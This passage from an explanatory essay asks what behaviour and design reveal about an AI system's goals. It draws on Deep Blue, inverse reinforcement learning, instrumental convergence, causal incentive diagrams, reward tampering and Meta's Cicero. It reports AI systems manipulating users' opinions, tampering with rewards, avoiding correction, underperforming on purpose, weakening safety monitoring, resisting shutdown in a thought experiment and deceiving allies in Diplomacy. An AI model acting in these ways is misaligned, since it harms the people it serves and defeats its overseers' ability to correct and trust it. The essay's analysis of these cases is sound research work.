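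This counters the claim that an accurate predictor must itself be an agent, but it doesn't show that training will produce a predictor that keeps prediction separate from agency. For that, Bengio and colleagues rely on what they call *consequence-invariant* training, in which no update to the network depends on what happened after anyone used its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world. Their scheme also uses the predictor to estimate the harm that releasing an answer could do, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. To cause serious harm by design, a predictor would therefore have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that such predictors are extremely rare and that nothing in training directly favors them. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues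 that predictors with agency occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

Suppose the harm required 50 particular errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 50 would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. But a predictor that had acquired a goal could make all 50 for the same reason, so multiplying the chances would be wrong. The argument therefore depends on how often training gives a predictor such a goal. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of a dangerous predictor is small if, among other assumptions, dangerous predictors are rare among the networks from which training could start. They give reasons for this assumption but don't prove it.

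A prediction can also influence the world when the system making it has no hidden goal. If a trusted system says a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas the bank may survive if the system says it is safe. Either prediction could turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. The 2025 paper's solution is to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. That question has one correct probability, although people who read the answer may still act on it.

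The 2026 proof covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims, not harm from unintentional errors or deliberate misuse. The design it concerns is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it.

Bengio has since extended the proposal, and in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin he argued that the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically sound in practice. In the 2026 design, any goal-seeking would come from ordinary code around the predictor. Engineers could inspect that code, as Deep Blue's team could inspect its evaluation function, but they would still have to trust the predictor's estimates of what each action would do.

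## What observers can learn from behaviour alone, and what design adds

Garry Kasparov had to judge Deep Blue mostly by its moves. In the first game of their 1997 rematch, the machine was already losing when a bug caused it to move a rook to the far end of the board. Kasparov pushed a pawn, and the game ended. The rook move looked pointless, but Kasparov's side reportedly took it as a sign that the machine was calculating extremely far ahead.

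### The rook move

Hsu described the bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. Without it, the machine would have played a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It was related to how the program managed its time and had troubled the team for over a month. Joseph Hoane fixed it on the night after Kasparov's win.

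Murray Campbell gave a similar account to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). According to the journalist Klint Finley, Campbell said the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. The control premise failed because the move played was not the one the search preferred.

Silver argued that the move shook Kasparov's confidence. In his account, which Andy Boyd of the University of Houston retells, Kasparov concluded that such counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence. The inference had some basis, because a program that could see far enough ahead would have had no reason to prefer the other rook move if that move also lost, only more slowly. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first doubted that there had been a bug. He suggested that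 the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have required an extremely deep search. He changed his mind when another contributor quoted Hsu's book.

Two of the machine's builders say the bug was real, but the evidence that it affected the match is much weaker. Campbell told Silver only that it "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue," as quoted by MacSurfer. Hyatt accepted the bug but called its supposed effect on Kasparov speculation, and Boyd writes that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. A week after the match, Kasparov called the second game decisive and said it had left a scar in his memory.

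Some writers seem to confuse the two games. Finley notes that accounts differ on when the unsettling move came, and quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a refined move that defended "while ahead." That can't be the rook move, since Deep Blue was losing when it played it.

Kasparov also misread the second game. He expected any computer to make a queen move that seemed to win a pawn, but Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move that he thought only the world's best players could find. Later in the game, it overlooked a way for him to force a draw by endless checks. He couldn't see how one machine could do both, and suggested that people had helped it.

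Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, points to a more ordinary explanation. The machine ranked the queen move first until it searched one step deeper. The move's score then fell from 55 to 32, below the bishop move's 37. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the machine searched deep enough to find the problem with the queen move, but the draw was a few plies too deep. The two moves are what one would expect from a search that stops at a certain depth, though they are hard to reconcile with a general level of understanding.

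### Inferring a reward from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is a way to find behaviour that earns a given reward. The observer lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each and where those actions lead, then searches for a reward that would make the observed actions good choices. Researchers use it when they want a machine to pursue a person's goal in new places rather than copy the person's movements.

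Early methods, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), most later methods assume that people make random mistakes, and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. MacDermott and colleagues made the same assumption about their mouse.

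Many different rewards are consistent with the same actions. A chess program that scores a win, draw and loss as +1, 0 and −1 will make the same moves if its programmers change the scores to 10, 5 and 0. A score of 0 for every result is also consistent with any game the program plays, because every move is then as good as any other. A program that scores a draw as +0.5 instead of 0 may play a whole tournament without facing a decision where that changes its move.

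Armstrong and Mindermann take two kinds of ambiguity from a 2016 paper by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. The first is harmless, because it comes from changing the scale of the agent's rewards, which leaves its order of preference the same. The second comes from having seen the agent in too few situations, and an observer who can design the tests can remove it.

For example, suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw some unknown amount *d*. A gamble that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so the program should prefer it to a certain draw whenever *p* is greater than (1 + *d*)/2. The observer first sets up a position where the program must choose between a certain draw and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning. If the program takes the draw, the next position offers a gamble with a 75% chance. Each choice halves the range that could contain the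 program's threshold, so ten positions locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point, which gives *d* to within about 0.002.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, inferring an agent's goals from behaviour alone requires that the agent maximise its reward perfectly, observe everything relevant and generalise perfectly to each new environment. Suppose a game-playing program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but mistakes a 60% chance of winning for a 45% chance. It will choose a certain draw over the gamble, and an observer who assumes it judged the odds correctly will wrongly conclude that it values a draw at 0.2 or more.

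### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer can tell an agent's preferences from its mistakes. They divide the agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases and errors. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further watching can't help.

Any reward fits an agent's behaviour if one pairs it with a suitable planner, the procedure that turns a reward into actions. Even the opposite reward fits if the planner always does the worst thing possible. Suppose a perfectly rational program can choose among three moves that it scores +1, 0 and −1. It picks the first. A perfectly anti-rational program, which always picks the move with the lowest score, makes the same choice if its scores are reversed to −1, 0 and +1. The two programs will agree in every position,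 so an observer can't tell them apart by designing more tests.

The same thing happens with a full search. If someone reverses the sign of a chess program's evaluation function and swaps "highest" and "lowest" throughout the search, the program makes the same moves as before.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the anti-rational explanation by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, even though the anti-rational one seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so the rational and anti-rational explanations are about equally simple.

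Other bad explanations are simple as well. In one, the agent gets a point for doing whatever it does, and it always takes the action with the most immediate reward. In another, the agent has no preferences, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. If the true explanation takes 10,000 lines of code, either of these needs little more than that, because it can run the original code to find the agent's action and then add a line or two about the reward.

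Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer than the bad ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate how much of each price came from liking the product and how much came from the number. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may change their mind when asked the questions in a different order.

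This last part of the argument is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. The conjecture is also less plausible for a chess engine than for a person, because an engine's search and evaluation function may well be the shortest description of its play. But reversing both would give an equally short description of the same play, so simplicity alone could not identify the right one.

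People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, such as a rough idea of what counts as sensible behaviour. Everyone watching Deep Blue assumed that it was trying to win, rather than trying to lose and choosing its moves badly. They had good design evidence for this, because they knew IBM had built it to win.

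### What the code adds

Someone who can read a chess program's code can use it to reject each of the bad explanations. If the program has no preferences and produces fixed moves, its code should contain a table or a set of rules for choosing them, not a comparison of future positions. If it gets a point for each particular move, it should assign scores to the moves themselves. Deep Blue instead scored the positions that moves led to.

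Suppose an engineer finds that the anti-rational program gives winning positions low numbers and then picks the lowest. Programmers often write scores as penalties to minimise, so the natural reading is that these numbers are penalties and the program's goal is to win. It would be perverse to conclude that the program prefers losing and keeps failing at it. The selection premise concerns which futures a program chooses, so reversing the sign of the scores and then picking the lowest instead of the highest doesn't change the program's goal.

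Knowing the design helps more with ordinary mistakes. If a program turns down a gamble with a 60% chance of winning, an observer can't tell from the refusal whether it misjudged its chances or was cautious. An engineer can find out by printing the program's forecast and its scores separately. A forecast of 45% and a score of 0 for a draw would show that it misjudged its chances, while a forecast of 60% and a score of 0.5 for a draw would show that it was cautious.

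Separating an agent's forecasts from its preferences is harder with a trained network, because its weights aren't divided into the two. Someone watching Leela's network pass up winning sacrifices could not have told whether it preferred safety or misjudged the sacrifices. The researchers had to run the search used in its training to find out which moves that training favoured.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

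In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in a new environment when the observer already knows its goal. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and makes the best decision according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed. They then look for decisions that every world model fitting the observations rules out.

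One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, A works for half and B works for all. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

B looks like the obvious choice. But the drug also changes the blood pressure of the other 60%, and nobody has seen how either treatment works for those patients at the new level. They may differ from the first group in fitness or in other ways that affect the treatment. The system's model may imply that:

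- B works for none of them and A works for all of them. B then helps 40% of all patients and A helps 20% + 60%, or 80%.
- B works for all of them and A for none. B then helps 100% and A helps 20%.

B's expected advantage over A therefore lies anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. Because both world models fit everything the observers have seen, the observers can't rule out either treatment.

The range depends on how familiar the new situation is. If a fraction *f* of the original patients had that level of blood pressure, and the treatments worked for them in the same proportions, B's worst-case advantage would be *f* − (*f*/2 + 1 − *f*), or 1.5*f* − 1. This is positive when *f* is more than two-thirds, so observers could then be sure the system wouldn't choose A.

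Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, the range widens to between −0.55 and +0.88. If the system has learned its own idea of health, which counts a patient as well in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' test does, the range is −0.64 to +0.82. If nobody knows how the system's idea of health relates to the doctors' test, the range is −1 to +1. Observers who can't establish the evaluation premise therefore can't use this method to predict which treatment the system will choose, even from a long record of good decisions.

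Observers also learn nothing if the system has information that something has changed but the observers have no idea how it has changed. They can narrow the range of possible goals by watching the system in several environments, or by learning more about which factors influence which.

The ranges show which decisions are impossible under the assumptions, but they don't measure how likely the remaining ones are. A doctor who had seen B work so much better would reasonably bet that the system would choose B again, and would usually be right. But a safety guarantee also has to cover the unlikely world models.

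When people can read a program's world model, they may not need the bounds. Observers could not have learned from ordinary games that Deep Blue would fail under changed rules. But Campbell, who knew the design, told the Computer History Museum that even a slight change to how a pawn moves would require reprogramming the machine and perhaps building new hardware.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it fails at a task because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues defined a measure of goal-directedness for language models that accounts for ability. They test the abilities a task requires, then measure how fully the model uses them in pursuit of a goal.

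Suppose a task has two steps, and a model tested on each step separately completes the first 90% of the time and the second 80%. If it used both abilities fully and its errors were independent, it should complete the combined task about 72% of the time. A score of 70% would suggest that its failures come from limited ability, while a score of 40% would suggest that it could have done better.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably different from performance and generalised across tasks. This makes it more useful than a success rate for predicting a model's behaviour on new tasks. But a shortfall need not mean that the model is unwilling, because combining two steps can be a separate skill, and a model may lose track of the first result while working on the second.

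A model might also fail a test on purpose to serve some other goal. If it did so only on the combined task, the comparison would reveal a shortfall but not the reason. If it also deliberately did worse on the separate steps, it would look less capable. The researchers who tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids therefore counted its mistakes and also examined its activations to see how it represented the grid.

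### A machine with no documentation

Sometimes people can examine a machine but know nothing about its makers. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty describes a hypothetical giant alien machine with metal pipes hard enough to keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry electricity between its parts with almost no loss. An engineer who found it could infer that an intelligent designer had made it for some purpose, without knowing what the purpose was.

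This is reasonable because so few arrangements of metal would carry electricity that well. By the measure of optimisation power, the cables would be extremely unlikely to arise by accident, on almost any assumption about how the metal got there. The engineer can also tell from physics alone that the cables' immediate purpose is to carry electricity. But a hospital and a weapons factory both need electricity, so good cables give almost no evidence about which of them the machine resembles. The engineer is much like someone who has read AlphaZero's search code but has not seen how it scores a result.

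An engineer might narrow down a machine's purpose by following its cables. If most of the power goes to a furnace, the machine probably heats something. This method explains each part by what it does for another, but it doesn't explain what the machine's output is for. The engineer would have to know what the makers wanted with the heat to explain that.

Good design is also better evidence about the process that made a machine than about how the machine works. A pump may be very well engineered without comparing any futures, in which case only its makers satisfied the selection premise. Even the makers' foresight has to be inferred, since natural selection produced blood vessels, which are excellent pipes, without forecasting anything. Superconducting cables are better evidence of a designer because nothing like them is known to have evolved.

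Some parts of a machine may have no effect on what it does. Campbell recalled that Deep Blue's 1996 chips could recognise some patterns that the team didn't yet know how to use, so they gave those patterns no value. An engineer who took the chips apart might have identified the circuits correctly but wrongly concluded that the patterns influenced the machine's play. To find the error, the engineer would have had to check the values in the software, or disable the circuits and see whether any move changed.

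### Which premises each kind of evidence supports

The five premises need different kinds of evidence:

| Premise | What behaviour can show | What design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Good choices in unfamiliar situations, which habits may also produce | A search in the code, or a plan inside a network that researchers can change |
| Evaluation | Which results the agent prefers, if it is competent | The written score, or the objective that trained a learned one |
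| Prediction | Success, which may have other causes | Forecasts that people can compare with what happens |
| Control | Strange actions that point to an override | Overrides that someone has noticed in the code |
| Power | Results against opponents of known strength | A rough estimate from speed and depth of search |

Behaviour gives some support to the selection premise when a program plays well in positions that are new to it. Chess has too many positions for any machine to store a move for each, so the program must be calculating something. But it could be matching patterns, as a policy network may do, rather than comparing the outcomes of possible moves.

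Good behaviour can hide serious faults in an agent's evaluation function. Campbell said that programmers could find "the most horrendous errors" in a chess program that had been playing reasonable moves. Even if one term in the function favoured worse positions, the search and the other terms usually led to a sensible move, so an observer might notice the fault only in the rare position where that term decided the move.

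Behaviour can reveal faults in an agent's control that even its designers had missed. Deep Blue's team had written the program and could read every line, but they learned of its time-management bug because the machine gave away a pawn against Christiansen. They then needed the code to find the cause. Kasparov saw the effect of the same bug in the first game, but without the code or the log he couldn't tell whether the move was random or very deep.

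## What a known goal implies about the means a program will use

Deep Blue's team knew the machine was trying to win, so they predicted that it would refuse a draw whenever its score showed an advantage. They were predicting a kind of action rather than a particular move or the final result. People can often make such predictions from a known goal because some means are useful for nearly every way of reaching that goal, and a few are useful for nearly any goal.

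### Means that serve many goals

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make diamonds both need energy and raw materials. Arbital calls a kind of strategy *instrumentally convergent* if, for most goals, the best plan anyone could find is of that kind. To make "most goals" more definite, Arbital uses a thought experiment covering every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as a utility function. If at least 90% of them seem to call for gathering resources, then gathering resources is convergent. Nobody can carry out this count, so in practice the claim rests on judgment. The claim is compatible with Vinge's Principle, because people may be unable to foresee how a superintelligence would gather energy, yet still guess correctly that it would prefer gathering more to never gathering any.

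In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play when it is off. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would break into other machines and copy itself, but Deep Blue, which had much the same goal, did none of the things he describes.

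### When "it would do this" follows

A program's goal implies that it will use a particular means only if the program can use that means, foresees what it would achieve, and has no better option. Deep Blue had to stay switched on to win at chess, but it did not meet the first condition because it could output only chess moves, and no chess move keeps a computer switched on.

It also lacked the foresight to resist being switched off. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a program would resist an off-switch if it knew that it was a computer, that it had an off-switch, and that its goals were less likely to come about if someone used the switch. It would also have to follow consequences from one domain into another. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Chess programs are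 similarly specialized. A program can sometimes learn to seek something useful without foresight, though. If it does better whenever its programmers give it more computing power, training may reinforce whatever it did before receiving that power, and it may end up seeking more out of habit.

A means can be useful without being the best one available. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket will get someone to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Suppose the chess robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and its staff are about to switch it off for the night, when it could win nine more. It has a 10% chance of stopping them, in which case it will win those nine games and another 200 over the next year. If it tries and fails, they will scrap it and it will win no more games. Resisting therefore yields an average of about 21 wins (0.1 × 209), while letting them switch it off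 yields 200. The robot should not resist, even though staying on would help it win.

Broad kinds of strategy are safer to predict than narrow ones. We can predict that a program will acquire resources more safely than that it will mine them with pickaxes, because better alternatives to pickaxes are much easier to think of than better plans than acquiring resources. Even a means that nearly always helps has exceptions. A chess program protects its pawns in most positions, but it will sacrifice one whenever doing so offers a better chance of checkmate.

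An observer can still predict that the agent will do at least as well as the best plan the observer can see. If an amateur notices that a chess engine can force checkmate in three moves, they can expect it to win, even if it plays something else. Arbital applies this to its paperclip maximiser: if turning all reachable matter into paperclips would produce 10⁵⁵ of them, an unopposed superintelligence with that goal should end up with at least that many, whatever it does. The argument requires the agent to be instrumentally efficient relative to the observer, so it fails for KataGo when the observer knows about the cyclic attack.

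The agent may also have other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. So anyone who argues that AI agents will disempower humanity has to show that the agents' other values would not stop them.

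People can check whether a hand-written evaluation function contains anything besides the known goal. They can't check a language model this way, and Thorstad relies partly on GPT-4o's answer that collecting keys without opening any chests would be counterproductive. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act as an agent, and GPT-OSS-20B did sometimes collect useless keys.

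It can be hard to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Whether a ship or a farm gives someone more power, for example, depends on whether they want to trade overseas or feed a village. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) therefore concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this claim may predict little. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

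### Drawing an agent's incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for working out which means could matter for a known goal. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which a square *decision node* stands for the agent's choice, a diamond-shaped *utility node* for what the agent is trying to maximise, and round *chance nodes* for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can influence the second. Arrows into the decision node show what information the agent has when it chooses.

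One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions so that clicks become easier to get. The diagram contains these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts (the decision)
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions
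- posts → clicks (the utility)
- later opinions → clicks

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on something if the agent can gain by influencing it. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision, through the thing in question, to the utility. Here, arrows lead from the posts to users' later opinions to clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence those later opinions. It doesn't allow one for the original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. The system would get more clicks if its users had started out with more convenient opinions, but it can't change the past. An earlier definition counted such cases as incentives anyway, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) set out to correct.

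Some invented numbers show what the incentive amounts to. Suppose that angry posts make the user angry, that calm posts leave the user calm, and that the user clicks at these rates:

| Posts | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 20% |
| Angry | 25% | 50% |

The system shows angry posts because they get 50%, while calm posts get 30%. We can test whether the user's opinions matter to this result by keeping the angry posts but imagining the user in the mood that calm posts would have produced. The rate then falls from 50% to 25%. Everitt and colleagues define the incentive by this kind of comparison, and it exists here because the two rates differ.

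A learning algorithm can discover such a strategy without anyone suggesting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which an algorithm's early recommendations polarised the users. Its later recommendations catered to that polarisation and succeeded more consistently.

### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the system tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than real clicks. In the new diagram, arrows run to predicted clicks from the posts and the model. No path to the utility passes through the user's later opinions, so the system no longer has an incentive to influence them. With the numbers above, calm posts would score 30% and angry posts 25%, so the system would show calm ones. It would still look for posts the user likes, because it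 would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If it was trained on data from people whom earlier recommendations had already made angry, it might predict a 50% chance of a click for angry posts, and the system would show those again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how each post would do if a user saw it on its own. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, later pointed out that the redrawn system may keep its incentive, depending on how the designers obtained the user model.

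Even without the incentive, the system may change people's opinions as a side effect. If calm users clicked on 35% of angry posts, the redesigned system would choose angry posts and its users would become angry, although it gained nothing from their anger. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive, for example by limiting what a system can affect, from hiding it by having the system plan as if its outputs did not influence the user. The redesign is closer to hiding the incentive, since the recommender's posts can still influence people.

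A path in a diagram also doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* influence another, and the actual influence may be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals. Even this requires the arrows to be correct. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, either.

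The incentive may belong to the training process more than to the finished program. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will behave as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose weights no longer change once training ends. For a recommender without a search, the diagram therefore mainly helps to predict which behaviours training will favour.

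### An agent that can change its own reward

Some agents can raise their reward by changing how it is calculated, which Everitt and colleagues call *reward tampering*. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area, so the reward at each step should be the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. But the grid also has one tile for rocks and one for diamonds, and the agent can step on a tile to switch the value of that kind of object between −1 and +1.

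Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. An agent that brings in only the diamond, as intended, earns 1 point a step. An agent that sets both values to +1 and brings in everything earns 3, although by the user's standard it scores 1 − 2, or −1. The diagram shows the problem as a second path from the agent's actions to the reward. The intended path runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and the second runs through the tiles.

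The remedy is to have the agent use its current reward function to score the futures it predicts. Stepping on a tile then gains it nothing, because it doesn't use the new value to compare those futures. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a version of the grid where the agent could push around the words that defined its reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent soon learned that tampering increased its reward. The redesigned agent did not tamper. It earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

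The two versions of the remedy behave differently if the tiles start with the wrong values and reward rocks instead of diamonds, an error that a visit to the user would correct. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later choices will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, just as an agent that builds a successor has a reason to pass on its current goal. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds.

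For these results, Everitt and colleagues assume, among other things, that changing the reward function has no direct effect on anything else. This assumption would fail if, for instance, others could inspect the reward function, because the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The analysis also concerns only the objective that designers give an agent, so it doesn't cover a trained network that has learned to pursue something else.

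### What a program will not do

A beginner playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky (2015) uses this example in *Cognitive uncontainability* to show that an agent can be unpredictable in one domain while its behavior in the wider world is easy to bound.

The prediction that Deep Blue would try to win by playing chess, not by knocking over the table, was about as safe as a prediction from design can be. Its model represented only chess positions, so its search could not include a falling table. It could output only chess moves, which can't knock anything over. Its makers had tuned it for playing chess, so it had no chance to learn another way of winning.

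We can be less sure what other programs won't do. Nobody can read what MuZero's hidden states represent, so a prediction about what it won't do has to rest on the facts that it outputs only game moves and was trained entirely inside games.

Giving a program a narrow model doesn't reliably limit its means if it learns by trial and error, because it can learn to use an effect that it doesn't represent. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use this bug to maximise its score directly. A network might also find such a sequence by chance in training and repeat it because it had raised its score, without representing code. Its designers might have assumed that a program that sees only the screen and presses only the buttons could do nothing except play the game.

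A program's outputs can have more effects than they seem to, because every computer is part of the real world. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses player that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. An ordinary game program can't plan this, since it represents neither radios nor bystanders. But a program can also have effects it never planned. For example, a chess engine may crash the computer it runs on, even though no crash appears in its search.

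Language-model agents have few of these limits. They learn from text about almost everything, including off-switches, and their outputs can be commands to a computer. In 2016, Arbital judged that machine learning was not yet advanced enough for instrumental convergence to appear. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. The cause was unknown, so the case is not clear evidence of instrumental reasoning. But nobody could have ruled out such reasoning by arguing that the agents were unable to represent or affect the monitoring.

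### Cicero's promises

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program whose design was supposed to make it mostly honest. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. Promises aren't binding, and lying is common. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

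On each turn, Cicero worked as follows:

1. It predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and its conversations with them, and chose its best orders in response.
2. It gave a language model an *intent*, which consisted of the orders it planned for itself and a set of plausible orders for the recipient that would suit Cicero best. The language model wrote a message to match.
3. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to harm Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack.
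4. Whenever it sent or received a message, it planned again. At the end of the turn, it played its latest plan.

Experts judged 93% of a sample of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, even before filtering. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners."

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and found many deceptions that the original paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England.

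Replanning explains how a program can send honest messages and still break its promises. Cicero might plan to keep its fleet out of the English Channel and tell England so. If Germany then offers to support an attack, Cicero plans again, finds that attacking scores higher, and attacks. The message to England matched the plan when Cicero sent it, but nothing required Cicero to keep to that plan.

What Cicero had said did have a small influence on its orders. It chose the orders *a* with the highest value of

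*u*(*a*) + 0.003 ln *τ*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is their expected value and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human player would give them after the same conversation. Suppose that someone who had made the promise would keep it 90% of the time and would make this particular attack 1% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. If *u* measures a share of the game's points, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of less than one and a half percentage points. It also did not model how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game, so its planning left out the cost of losing an ally's trust. Anyone who knew this about its design should have expected it to break promises.

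Another case is harder to explain by replanning. Cicero, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, because Cicero had planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise.

The messages clearly misled England, which meets Park and colleagues' definition of deception, but they don't show that Cicero planned the lie. Its planning covered only the current turn. The part of an intent that dealt with later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about the future did not have to match anything Cicero had planned. The language model also sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the intent it was given, and in a test, the filter meant to catch these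 messages found only 65% of them. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing the intent behind each message.

Some of Cicero's false statements had nothing to do with orders. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Tying messages to planned moves could not prevent this, because an intent contained only moves.

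Cicero's makers conceded in their paper that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. But Park and colleagues quote one of them, Mike Lewis, as saying that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. That claim is hard to defend even if every message was sincere when Cicero sent it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) distinguishes lies from broken commitments, and a player can break a commitment intentionally without having lied. When Cicero attacked an ally, it was carrying out its latest plan, which it had chosen because that plan scored best.

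Other players can use the same reasoning to protect themselves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A proposal deserves suspicion if the player making it would gain a lot by breaking it, even if that player means it at the time.

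## Approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

Deep Blue's team decided to switch it on without knowing which moves it would make. An AI system that designs a more capable version of itself has to make the same kind of decision because, by Vinge's Principle, it can't list everything its successor will do.

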